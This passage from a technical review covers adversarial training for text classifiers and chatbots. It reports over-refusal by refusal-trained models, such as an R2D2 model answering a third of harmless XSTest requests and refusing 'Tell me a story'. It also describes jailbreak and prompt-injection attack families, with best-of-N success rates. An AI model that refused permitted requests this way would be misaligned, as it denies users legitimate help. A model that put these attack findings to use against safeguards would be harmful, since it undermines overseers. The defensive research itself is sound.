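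Tokenisation doesn't explain everything, though. Training Laya on character noise reduced the success of character noise itself by only 5.8 points. The training barely worked even against the attack it used, so its weak effect on Unicode tricks isn't simply a failure to carry over. The spam filter, by contrast, caught 99.5% of look-alike spam after training on it. The shortcut described above is the most likely reason for the difference. Unfamiliar tokens in the spam study's training set were a sign of spam, whereas Laya's altered rows had many different correct answers, so the model had to work out what the damaged words meant.

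### Deciding what counts as a family

The rule that training against one attack protects against others in its family is useful only if a defender can tell in advance which attacks belong to the same family. Otherwise the rule can become circular, with attacks grouped into a family because training on one helped against the other.

*From Hero to Zéroe* trained on each attack, tested on every other, and grouped the attacks partly by which ones protected against one another. One group removes or replaces characters, another shuffles letters, and a third respells words by their sound. The groups make sense, but look-alike characters fit poorly because training on any attack improved accuracy against them. Protection was also uneven within a group. In the tagging task, training on fully shuffled words raised accuracy by up to 3.8 points on words with only their inner letters shuffled, but training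 on those words raised accuracy on fully shuffled words by less than half a point.

Salman and colleagues defined their classes by how the edits work, but some of the assignments are debatable. They put replacing a whole word in the same class as inserting a letter. They describe look-alike letters as different from both training attacks because look-alikes work at the level of Unicode encoding, but one of those training attacks, invisible characters, works at that level too. A defender who reasoned from these labels might have expected training on invisible characters to protect against look-alikes.

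Khan and Akhil P took more care. They wrote all the attack families before running anything and recorded their predictions. They predicted that training on a single family would protect mainly against that family, with less than 40% of the benefit reaching others. This was badly wrong. Training on orders cut the success rate of those orders by 22.1 points and that of held-out injections and option-naming floods by 21.9 points. So families can be defined in advance, but even the people who wrote the attacks couldn't predict which families would protect against which.

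Researchers had already seen this problem in machine translation. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found that models trained on one kind of misspelling did poorly on others, and that training on a mixture protected only against the kinds in the mixture. Training on artificial misspellings did not protect against real ones. Two years later, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reported that it could, if the artificial misspellings also included deleted and inserted letters. The earlier training had failed on real misspellings mainly because it lacked these edits.

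In some held-out tests, defences lose almost no effectiveness against attacks they were not trained on. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) trained a detector of attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, leaving out one of four attack families each time. On average, the detector caught 99.98% of attacks from the omitted family. In *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a chatbot defence rejected 96.44% of attacks when trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, and 96.58% when trained on three families. The disguised attacks still contain a harmful request, so the families may share what matters most, as Laya's injected sentences did.

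A detector can also get near-perfect results by recognising which dataset a text came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors of malicious prompts on 18 datasets, many of them entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so identifying the dataset was often enough to classify the prompt. A separate classifier identified the dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin measured the detectors' performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. AUC was 0.996 when the training and test texts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was new.

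Leaving an attack family out of training doesn't remove this problem if the harmless texts in training and testing come from the same source. In the prompt-leakage test, the researchers split one set of harmless prompts between training and testing. The detector may recognise new attacks, but it could also have reached 99.98% by learning what those harmless prompts look like. A stricter test would use harmless texts from a new source as well as attacks from a new family.

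### An attacker who tries many strings

All the success rates so far describe one attempt per text, averaged over attack strings. An attacker who sees that one attempt has failed can make another. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. Over 90 attempts, it has about a 60% chance of working at least once, although the attack has not improved. They add that real attempts may not be independent and that some texts are harder to attack than others.

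Khan and Akhil P measured the effect directly by taking 34 held-out attack strings aimed at a particular wrong option and checking, for each item, whether the best of them succeeded. The table compares the results for the earlier fine-tuned Laya and the model trained on all four build families with the formula's value for a success rate of 5.3%.

| Strings tried per item | Earlier fine-tune | Trained on build families | Formula with p = 5.3% |
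|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 53.9% | 15.0% | 23.8% |
| 10 | 65.3% | 26.2% | 42.0% |
| 34 | 87.0% | 57.9% | 84.3% |

With one string, the model trained on the build families was fooled 77% less often than the earlier one. When the attacker could choose from all 34 strings, it was fooled only 33% less often. Training on orders alone gave almost the same result, 57.1%, so the other three families added no protection against this attacker.

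The formula overestimates the danger because some items are more vulnerable than others. Suppose that no string works on half the items, and that each attempt has a 10% chance of working on each of the others. The average success rate is 5%, but after 34 attempts the attacker has succeeded on 48.6% of the items and can never pass 50%. If each attempt had a 5% chance of working on every item, the figure would be 82.5%. A tester therefore needs to know how success rates vary across items as well as their average.

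Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this spread with a Beta distribution, the same kind that mixup uses for its weights. For a large number of attempts N, the success rate is then approximately

1 − C·N^(−α)

where C is a constant and α depends on how many items are very hard to attack. The more such items there are, the smaller α is and the more slowly success grows. With 100 attempts per item on chatbots, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Defenders can therefore estimate the risk from a persistent attacker without running every attempt.

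Single-attempt results can rank attacks or defences in the wrong order. Against one chatbot, Feng and colleagues found that an attack that succeeded less often than its rival on the first attempt had overtaken it by the fifteenth. One of Khan and Akhil P's defences renames the options A, B, C and so on, so that an option's original name in the text no longer matches any option. This lowered the attack's success rate from 23.2% to 20.8% with one string, but raised it from 87.0% to 92.9% with the best of 34.

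The 57.9% figure applies to an attacker who can try every string on every item and find out which one worked. A service that limits repeated attempts would lower it. But an attacker who writes new strings or searches for them automatically could do better than one who picks from a list, and the 34 strings include none of the attacks that use only character tricks, which the training did least to stop. The strongest combination that Khan and Akhil P tested put the cleaning rules written with the held-out families in mind in front of the model trained on all four families. The average string fooled this combination on 2.8% of items, and the best of 34 fooled it on 34.6%.

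## How the cost grows as more attack types are covered

A defender who wants protection from several attack families usually has to train on examples from each of them. Every added family can increase the time needed to make the examples and train on them. It can also lead to more errors on unaltered texts and, for some defences, slower classification of each text. These last two effects continue for as long as the model is in use.

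### The cost of one more recipe

Suppose a training set has n texts, training on one text takes t seconds, and adversarial training lasts E epochs. In each epoch the defender attacks a share γ of the texts with each of m recipes, and recipe i takes a_i seconds per text. The total time is

E·n·[t(1 + γm) + γ·Σa_i]

The first term covers training on the original texts and the rewrites, and the second covers making the rewrites.

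Yoo and Qi measured how long two attack recipes, TextFooler and A2T, take to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews. At those speeds, attacking 4,000 reviews, a fifth of their training set, takes 19.2 hours with TextFooler and 6.7 hours with A2T. The attacks are repeated every epoch, and each additional recipe adds its own attack time. The table applies the formula to three adversarial epochs, assuming that training takes 0.05 seconds per review.

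| Recipes | Training | Making examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 hours | 0 | 0.8 hours |
| One at A2T's speed | 1.0 hours | 20.0 hours | 21.0 hours |
| One at TextFooler's speed | 1.0 hours | 57.6 hours | 58.6 hours |
| Six at A2T's speed | 1.8 hours | 119.8 hours | 121.6 hours |
| Six at TextFooler's speed | 1.8 hours | 345.4 hours | 347.2 hours |

Making the adversarial examples takes at least 95% of the time in any run that includes an attack, so speeding up the attack saves far more time than speeding up the training. Splitting the work across several graphics cards shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Adversarial data augmentation runs each attack only once, so making the examples for six recipes at TextFooler's speed would take 115 hours instead of 345.

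The formula counts attacked texts, but some attacks fail and yield no example. If a share s of attacks succeeds, each example takes a/s seconds. Against an ordinary BERT, A2T succeeds on 42.9% of reviews and TextFooler on 85.0%, so an example takes about 14 seconds with A2T and 20 with TextFooler. A2T is nearly three times as fast per review but only about 1.5 times as fast per example. Its examples also take longer to produce as training makes the model more resistant. Once its success rate has fallen to 12.7%, each example takes about 47 seconds, even if the time per review stays the same.

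Newer attacks need somewhat fewer queries. Attacks usually rank words by deleting them one at a time. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, first delete whole sentences to find the most influential one, then rank the words inside it. They report savings of up to 25.82% and give a drop from 484 queries to 362 as an example. But the 484 is for an earlier shortcut, which needed more queries than the usual ranking's 425 in the same test, so the saving over the usual ranking is 15%. With their best sentence-level setting for each model, the saving was 28% for GPT-2, while Llama 3 needed slightly more queries than with the usual ranking. These averages also exclude failed attacks, which a defender has to run too.

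### Three ways the total can grow

One unit is the work of making one attack recipe's examples for a full training run. The total depends on when the defender learns of the recipes and whether attackers combine them.

| Number of recipes | All known at the start: m | Full retraining after each new one: m(m + 1)/2 | Every combination trained separately: 2^m − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
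| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 21 | 63 |
| 9 | 9 | 45 | 511 |

Computing time grows linearly with the number of recipes if the defender knows them all at the start. If they appear one after another, and the defender retrains on every known recipe each time, the total for m recipes is 1 + 2 + … + m units. Six recipes then take 21 units instead of 6, and 21 units is about 50 days of computing at TextFooler's speed. Adversarial training takes this long because the defender has to run the old attacks again on the new model. With augmentation, the defender can keep the old examples and run only the new recipe, though the old examples were made for an earlier model.

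The last column applies if attackers mix recipes and the defender treats every mixture as a new one. Mixtures can beat a model that resists each attack separately. Suppose the correct label leads by 5 points and the attacker may change two words. A synonym lowers the lead by 3 at the first word and 1 at the second, while a typo lowers it by 1 at the first and 3 at the second. Two synonyms or two typos lower the lead by only 4, so the attack fails. A synonym at the first word and a typo at the second lower it by 6, which is enough to change the answer.

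Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested combinations of two attacks on image classifiers already trained against both. One attack changed every pixel slightly, and the other rotated and shifted the image. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 65.7% when the attacker could use only one attack per image to 56.0% when it could split its perturbation budget between the two. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

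Some mixtures add little, however. Combining two attacks that both change pixel values lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 61.1% to 58.0%. If a model's score is linear and the two attacks can lower it by d₁ and d₂, an attacker who spends a share β of the budget on the first attack lowers it by

βd₁ + (1 − β)d₂

which is never more than the larger of d₁ and d₂. Neural networks are roughly linear over small pixel changes, but not over rotations.

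Defenders of text models can also avoid exponential growth by running one search over several kinds of edit, as TextBugger does with typos and synonyms. Each new kind of edit adds candidates for each word, so the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of kinds.

### Training on the average or the worst attack

A defender with several attacks has to decide how to combine them. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways. Let x_i be the version of a training input that attack i produces. Average training minimises

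(1/m)·Σ L(θ, x_i, y)

and worst-case training minimises

max over i of L(θ, x_i, y)

If three attacks give losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 4.0, average training minimises their mean, 1.5, while worst-case training minimises only the largest, 4.0. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) matches average training to an attacker who picks an attack at random, and worst-case training to one who picks the best attack for each input. The second attacker is the more realistic threat if attackers can keep trying.

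Both methods run every attack on each input, so making the examples takes the same time. Worst-case training then updates the model on only one version of each input, which reduces the training term from t(1 + γm) to t(1 + γ). At the speeds above, that saves less than an hour out of several days.

Worst-case training often fails to give the best accuracy against the worst attack, even though it is designed to. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) found it slightly better overall than averaging, with exceptions when the attacks differed greatly in strength. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with three limits on how much an image may change: a cap on each pixel's change, a cap on the overall distance, and a cap on the sum of all changes, which allows large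 changes to a few pixels. The last column gives accuracy when the attacker can choose the best attack for each image.

| Training | Clean | Each pixel | Distance | Sum | Best of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Distance attack only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Worst case | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
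| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

On CIFAR-10, averaging beat worst-case training by 5.7 points. On MNIST, worst-case training did better, with 42.1% accuracy against 34.9% for averaging. Both methods were hard to tune. Only a tenth of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried for worst-case training on MNIST gave more than 40% accuracy. A defender who tried settings at random would need about ten full training runs to find a good one, which multiplies every figure in the cost tables by about ten.

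Multi steepest descent merges the attacks into one. At every step, it finds the best move under each of the three limits and takes the one that raises the loss most. The three moves come from the same gradient, so a step needs only one backward pass instead of three. On MNIST, the method reached 58.4% accuracy and was much easier to tune, with about 40% of settings giving more than 50% accuracy. The closest equivalent for text is a single search over both typos and synonyms.

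### When protection against one attack weakens another

Covering more attacks can also cost accuracy, because the best defence against one may be a poor defence against another. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for a simple artificial dataset. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₀ = y with probability p₀, and otherwise −y

x₁, …, x_d drawn from N(ηy, 1)

N(ηy, 1) is a bell curve centred on ηy with a standard deviation of 1. Take 100 weak features with η = 0.2. Their sum averages 20 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 10, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.4 moves that average to −20, and the sign is then wrong 97.7% of the time. A shift of 0.4 is too small to change the sign of the strong feature, x₀. But an attacker who can change any features by a total of 2 can turn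 x₀ from 1 to −1, though this attack hardly affects a classifier that uses the sum of the weak features.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can have an average error below 50% across these two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The conflict is milder on real images, where models trained against several attacks usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than models trained against each attack separately.

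Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured such conflicts in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*. They took an image classifier that already resisted small pixel changes, fine-tuned it for three epochs on one attack at a time, and recorded how its accuracy changed under each of the others. Training on small pixel changes helped against most attacks that alter an image more visibly, such as simulated snow and fog, but training on most of those visible attacks weakened the model against small pixel changes. Over all pairs of attacks, the losses in accuracy outweighed the gains.

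It isn't clear how common such conflicts are in text. Salman and colleagues' spam filter caught more look-alike spam after training on nine attacks than after training on two, and none of the other tested attacks got past it much more often. But they altered only spam, so a shortcut that worked against one attack could work against all of them.

### Running fewer attacks

The simplest way to stop training time growing with the number of attacks is to run one attack per input instead of all of them. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) describes a method that picks the attack at random. The average attack time then replaces the sum in the cost formula. But each attack also supplies fewer examples, about 190 if 21 attacks share 4,000 examples per epoch. A2T gained little from more than 4,000 examples per epoch, which suggests that dividing a fixed number among several attacks could work. However, Yoo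 and Qi trained on only one attack at a time.

Random choice can also pick the same attack several times in a row and push the model away from what it had learned about the others. Wang and colleagues therefore choose attacks with a method from the study of slot machines, where a gambler must decide between the machine that has paid best and machines with too few tries to judge. Each attack v gets a score:

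exp(αR_v) + √(2 log N / N_v)

Attacks with higher scores are more likely to be picked. R_v estimates how much training on the attack has recently helped, both against that attack and against the others. N is the total number of picks, and N_v is the number for this attack. After 1,000 picks, the second term is 1.18 for an attack picked 10 times and 0.37 for one picked 100 times, which favors attacks that have rarely been picked. Wang and colleagues report better overall robustness with little computation, though only for images.

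Defenders can also update a trained model instead of retraining it from scratch. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, call full retraining after every new attack "trivial (but expensive)". They train an image classifier for 100 epochs, then for 10 more whenever a new attack appears. If six attacks arrived one at a time and each full retraining covered every attack known so far, full retraining would require 2,100 epochs' worth of attacks ((1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) × 100). Updating would require only 150 if each batch used a single attack.

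But a model updated only on the newest attack loses some of its protection against earlier ones. Dai and colleagues reduce this forgetting by adding a penalty to the loss:

λ · max over x′ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖

Here h(x) is the list of scores the model gives the categories before softmax, x′ is an altered version of x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They proved that the difference in loss between two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move these scores. In a test with three attacks, the penalty raised accuracy against the worst of them by 5.48 percentage points.

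### A small adapter for each attack

For text, the main attempt to avoid retraining is AdpMixup, which Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, introduced. It uses adapters, small sets of extra weights inserted into a language model whose original weights stay fixed. One adapter learns from ordinary texts and another from the adversarial examples of each known attack. When a new attack appears, the defender trains one new adapter and leaves the others alone. Despite its name, AdpMixup mixes the adapters' weights rather than training examples:

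θ = θ₀ + βA_clean + (1 − β)A_adv

Here θ₀ is the original model, and A_clean and A_adv are the two adapters. AdpMixup chooses a new β for every text it classifies:

1. Classify the text with the clean adapter and calculate the entropy of the answer, H = −Σp log p, which is high when the model is unsure.
2. Convert H to a weight, (H_max − H) / (H_max − H_min), using the highest and lowest entropies from 100 ordinary training texts.
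3. Calculate a second weight in a similar way from the adversarial adapter, and average the two to get β.
4. Blend the adapters and classify the text again. With several known attacks, do this for each one and average the blended weights.

Suppose the entropies of the 100 ordinary texts range from 0.01 to 0.69. If the clean adapter's probabilities for a review are 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy H is 0.056 and the first weight is 0.93, so the clean adapter counts heavily. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, H is 0.673 and the first weight is 0.03.

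This depends on the clean adapter having low confidence on adversarial examples. It probably does on many of them, because a greedy attack stops as soon as the label flips. But a classifier can also be confidently wrong, as BERT was about "Spotless performance by the actor". In such a case, the first weight would favour the adapter that the attack had just fooled. An attacker who knew about AdpMixup could keep changing words until the clean adapter gave the wrong answer with high confidence. Nguyen and Le did not test against such an attacker.

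### What AdpMixup achieved

Nguyen and Le trained models on one, two or three word-swap attacks and tested them on the attacks left out of training. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy, averaged over five datasets, first on unaltered texts and then on attacked ones. The adapter average combines the same adapters in equal shares.

| Training | One known attack | Two known attacks | Three known attacks |
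|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.7% / 49.7% | 91.7% / 49.7% | 91.7% / 49.7% |
| Adversarial examples added | 89.9% / 60.4% | 90.2% / 61.4% | 86.1% / 64.0% |
| Adapter average | 90.6% / 64.7% | 87.3% / 62.1% | 76.4% / 59.8% |
| AdpMixup | 91.6% / 65.7% | 89.6% / 68.0% | 91.6% / 69.1% |

With ordinary adversarial training, going from one known attack to three raised accuracy on attacked texts by 3.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 3.8. AdpMixup gained 3.4 points on attacked texts and ended with the same clean accuracy, despite a dip at two attacks. The fixed average got worse on both measures, so choosing β separately for each text clearly matters. (The paper's discussion credits AdpMixup with 65.8%, 66.8% and 68.6%, but its table gives those figures for a model trained only on adversarial examples.)

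Whether the loss of clean accuracy is worth it depends on how many texts are attacks. If q is the share of attacked texts, overall accuracy is

(1 − q)·clean accuracy + q·accuracy on attacked texts

Adversarial training on one attack beats ordinary training only if more than 14% of texts are attacks. With three known attacks, the threshold rises to 28%. For AdpMixup with three attacks, it is about 0.5%. These thresholds weight all errors equally, so they would be lower for a defender who worries more about missed attacks than false alarms.

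The scores for attacked texts almost certainly come from fixed test sets. Nguyen and Le describe testing on "adversarial datasets" made with other attacks, but don't state outright whether they ran fresh attacks on each model. Their baseline is strong evidence that they did not. An undefended BERT got 52.5% of the TextFooler examples from SST-2 right, which is much closer to the 45% that Si and colleagues' reseeded models scored on a fixed set than to the 3% those models scored under fresh attacks. AdpMixup's gain from 49.7% to 69.1% was therefore measured on fixed test sets, and its accuracy under fresh attacks is unknown.

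A model can also do well on a fixed set of adversarial examples by learning to reverse its answers. In two-class sentiment classification, the attacked model labels every successful adversarial example as the opposite of its true class. BERT trained only on PWWS examples classified 82.6% of the attacked SST-2 sentences correctly but only 19.3% of the unaltered ones, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It had apparently learned to answer the opposite of what a sentence seemed to mean. AdpMixup may partly rely on the same reversal for texts that the clean adapter classifies with low confidence.

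That would help explain why protection carried over between very different kinds of edit. The next table gives RoBERTa's average accuracy on attacked texts when one attack is known.

| Known attack → attack in the test | Ordinary training | Adversarial examples added | AdpMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word swap → another word swap | 50% | 60% | 66% |
| Character edit → another character edit | 59% | 66% | 70% |
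| Character edit → word swap | 50% | 56% | 62% |
| Word swap → character edit | 59% | 63% | 65% |

AdpMixup trained on character edits gained 12 points on word swaps, more than the 10 it gained on other character edits. In Khan and Akhil P's tests, by contrast, training on character noise barely helped even against character noise. Fresh attacks on AdpMixup would show whether its adapters had learned to read damaged text or only to distrust their first answer. (The 56% uses the paper's detailed results, because one figure in its summary appears to be a misprint.)

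### Moving the cost from training to use

Nguyen and Le compare how the methods' costs grow with the number of known attacks, m. An O(m) cost grows in proportion to m, and an O(1) cost stays the same as m grows.

| Method | Training | Storage | Classifying a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | O(1) | O(1) | O(1) |
| Adversarial examples added | O(m) | O(1) | O(1) |
| Average of whole models | O(m) | O(m) | O(1) |
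| Adapter average | about O(1) | about O(1) | about O(1) |
| AdpMixup | about O(1) | about O(1) | O(m) |

The training column understates how long AdpMixup takes, because it leaves out the time needed to make adversarial examples, which was by far the largest part of the A2T calculation. Each new attack still needs its own examples and its own adapter. Training an adapter isn't always quicker than training the whole model. On one of the five datasets, Nguyen and Le trained adapters for 20 epochs and whole models for 5. AdpMixup saves work because old attacks don't have to be run again when a new one is added, so six attacks arriving one at a time take 6 units instead of 21.

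However, AdpMixup takes longer to classify each text because it runs the model m + 2 times: once with the clean adapter, once with each of the m adversarial adapters and once with the blend. Suppose a website checks a million posts a day and each run takes 0.005 seconds. An ordinary classifier would need 1.4 hours of computing a day, and AdpMixup with six known attacks would need 11.1 hours. Within about five weeks, the extra time would add up to more than the 347 hours that adversarial training on six slow attack recipes takes.

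To reduce this cost, Nguyen and Le suggest using the extra adapters only when the clean adapter's weight falls below a threshold. In a test where 15% of texts were adversarial, a threshold of 0.4 sent at most about 30% of texts through the full procedure. They put the resulting cost at 0.3m, but that leaves out the first run, which every text needs. Counting all the runs gives

1 + 0.3(m + 1)

or 3.1 runs per text with six known attacks, compared with 8 without the threshold. The shortcut missed a quarter of the adversarial examples and lowered overall accuracy from 88.3% to 85.6%.

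## The same choice in training chatbots to refuse harmful requests

Developers who want a chatbot to refuse harmful requests face the same choice as developers of classifiers. They can train on adversarial texts, which take a long time to make, or on shifts in embedding space, which are quick to compute but may not match the texts attackers write. Attackers use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Suffix attacks add a string of tokens to the end of the request, paraphrase attacks reword it, and other jailbreaks use human-written templates.

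### Training without a fixed label

A film review keeps its correct label when an attacker swaps a word, so a defender can train on the new text with the old label. A harmful request has no such label, because a chatbot could give countless harmful answers and countless acceptable refusals. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a test set of harmful requests and a training method called R2D2, therefore adds up three losses:

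L = −log(1 − p(harmful answer)) − log p(refusal) − log p(good answer to a harmless request)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a particular text. Suppose a model under attack assigns a probability of 0.6 to a harmful answer and 0.1 to a refusal. The first two losses are 0.92 and 2.30. If training changes the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.9, the losses fall to 0.01 and 0.11. The third loss is necessary because a model could make the first two very small by refusing everything.

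Most attacks on classifiers succeed with any wrong label, but the attacks used to train chatbots search for a prompt that makes one particular harmful answer likely. The inner step of the min-max objective therefore raises the probability of that answer.

### Concrete prompts or shifted embeddings

R2D2 trains on suffix attacks. One attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 20 minutes on one GPU. The training run had 500 steps with eight attacked prompts each, so attacking every prompt from scratch would have taken about 1,333 GPU-hours. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts and, at each step, improves eight of them a little against the current model. Every 50 steps it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. The run still took 128 GPU-hours.

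Suffix attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, a chatbot with conventional safety training. R2D2 helped less against attacks that did not resemble suffix attacks, and its developers concluded that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the suffixes with small shifts to the request's embeddings. Their method, CAT, takes ten gradient steps inside a ball around each token's embedding, with a radius of 5% to 10% of an average embedding's length. They report that CAPO, a variant that needs no harmless training data, takes at least 299 times less compute than R2D2. By their count, CAT needs about 708 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2.

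Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, shifted the hidden representations at four layers as well as the embeddings. On Llama 3 8B, ordinary refusal training cut the success rate of suffix attacks from 19.7% to 3.9%, and adding the shifts cut it to 0.9%. For an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, refusal training alone raised the success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, but refusal training with the shifts lowered it to 3.3%.

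Counting passes overstates the saving in computing time. R2D2 used over 700 times as many passes as Sheshadri and colleagues' method, but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours. In a later comparison, CAT took 13.3 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model, about a tenth of R2D2's total.

Training on small shifts to embeddings can protect against attacks made of real text, even though most shifted embeddings don't correspond to any text. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning without the shifts, the model became no more robust. They also found that models' losses under embedding attacks and under suffix attacks had a correlation of 0.99, but the p-value they give is consistent with a sample of only four models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. For a simplified kind of transformer,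 it derives a limit on the harm that text attacks can do, and the limit falls as the radius of the shifts used in training grows.

### How MixAT combines them

*MIXAT* (2025) introduced a method that applies embedding shifts to paraphrased requests. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases of a request x, and B(ε) is a ball of radius ε, the training region is

R(x) + B(ε)

In half the training batches, MixAT picks a paraphrase of the request and searches the ball around it for the shift that makes a harmful answer most likely. In the other half, it searches around the original request, as CAT does.

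MixAT starts training from paraphrases that CAT usually cannot reach from the original request. CAT shifts each token's embedding but keeps the number of tokens the same, so it cannot turn a ten-word request into a fifty-word paraphrase. Even when a paraphrase has the same length, the ball CAT searches is usually far too small to include it. If the original were at (0, 0), a paraphrase at (3, 4) and the radius 0.1, CAT would explore only a fiftieth of the distance between them.

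Like MixAT, AMDA combines concrete adversarial examples with points in a continuous space, but AMDA's points usually lie between two unrelated texts and have blended labels. MixAT uses a gradient to move a short distance from a single adversarial prompt, and the desired answer is still a refusal. It therefore trains the model on the area around each attack, which AMDA rarely reaches.

The developers tested whether this placement matters by building a variant, DualAT, that trains on unshifted paraphrases and on shifts around the original requests, but never combines the two. Across nine mixing ratios, from 10% to 90% paraphrases, at least one attack succeeded on an average of 13.9% of requests with MixAT and 37.8% with DualAT. MixAT did better at eight of the nine ratios. This is better evidence for mixing than AMDA provides, because MixAT and DualAT both use paraphrases and shifts.

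Making new attacks during training also helped. When the developers instead made all the examples in advance against the original model, as ADA does, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr-7B, a small open chatbot, and from 25% to 52.5% for Llama 3 8B.

### Results on Zephyr-7B

The "at least one attack" measure counts a harmful request as a failure if the model answers it when asked directly or under any of six attacks. It reflects the risk from a persistent attacker better than the average success rate does. The table also shows how many of 250 harmless requests each model answered, using requests from XSTest, a set designed to reveal models that refuse too much.

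| Training | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered | Estimated training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| Paraphrases alone | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| CAT, published model | 70.0% | 50.8% | – |
| CAT, retrained | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| DualAT | 22.5% | 47.2% | – |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with suffix attacks added | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

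Paraphrase training and CAT each leave the model open to attacks that the other handles well. After paraphrase training, suffix attacks succeeded 55.0% of the time and paraphrase attacks 2.5%. Against the published CAT model, the rates were 5.0% for suffix attacks and 40.0% for paraphrase attacks. With MixAT, they were 12.5% and 0%.

Adding suffix attacks to a tenth of MixAT's training mix halved the main failure rate but made training take nearly eight times as long on the same hardware. As in the model of training time for classifiers, generating examples of one slow attack takes most of the time.

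The developers also trained Zephyr-7B with two versions of latent adversarial training. One failed on 97.5% of requests. The other failed on 52.5%, but its score on easy multiple-choice science questions fell from 81.0% to 31.7%, not far above guessing. They had trouble tuning the method, so it may be able to do better than these results.

### Refusals and a small test set

MixAT training led three other models to refuse more harmless requests than Zephyr-7B did. After the training, Zephyr-7B answered 74.0% of the XSTest requests, while Llama 3 8B answered only 40.0%, Qwen2.5-14B 40.4% and Qwen2.5-32B 47.2%. Those three had each answered at least 98% before it. XSTest requests are written to look suspicious, so ordinary users would meet fewer refusals. On 40 simpler harmless requests, the MixAT models answered 85% to 97.5%. Results also vary between training runs, and three MixAT runs on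 Zephyr-7B that differed only in their random seeds produced models that answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the XSTest requests.

Standard tests of usefulness can miss this problem. Xhonneux and colleagues found that researchers often measured safety with a chat template, the formatting that marks text as a conversation, but measured usefulness without it. With the template, the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It had partly learned to refuse commands, and rephrasing a harmful command as a polite question could also get an answer. CAT refused far fewer harmless requests, but it still refused about half of those in the broader XSTest comparison.

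The robustness results come from only 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. MixAT failed on six, and the version with suffix attacks failed on three. This difference alone could easily be chance, but the additional training also helped on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, by four requests each, which makes a real improvement more likely.

Repeated attacks on one model can also have very different success rates. In three rounds against the same CAT model, attacks succeeded at least once on 70%, 40% and 55% of requests. This variation may explain a contradiction between two papers. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that the language-model rewriting attack succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. *MIXAT* reports 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT.

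MixAT's advantage over CAT is too large for this noise to explain. In a test with 240 requests and fewer attacks, at least one attack succeeded on 56.2% of requests against CAT and 6.7% against MixAT. But that test left out suffix attacks, which were MixAT's main weakness.

### Newer attacks and training methods

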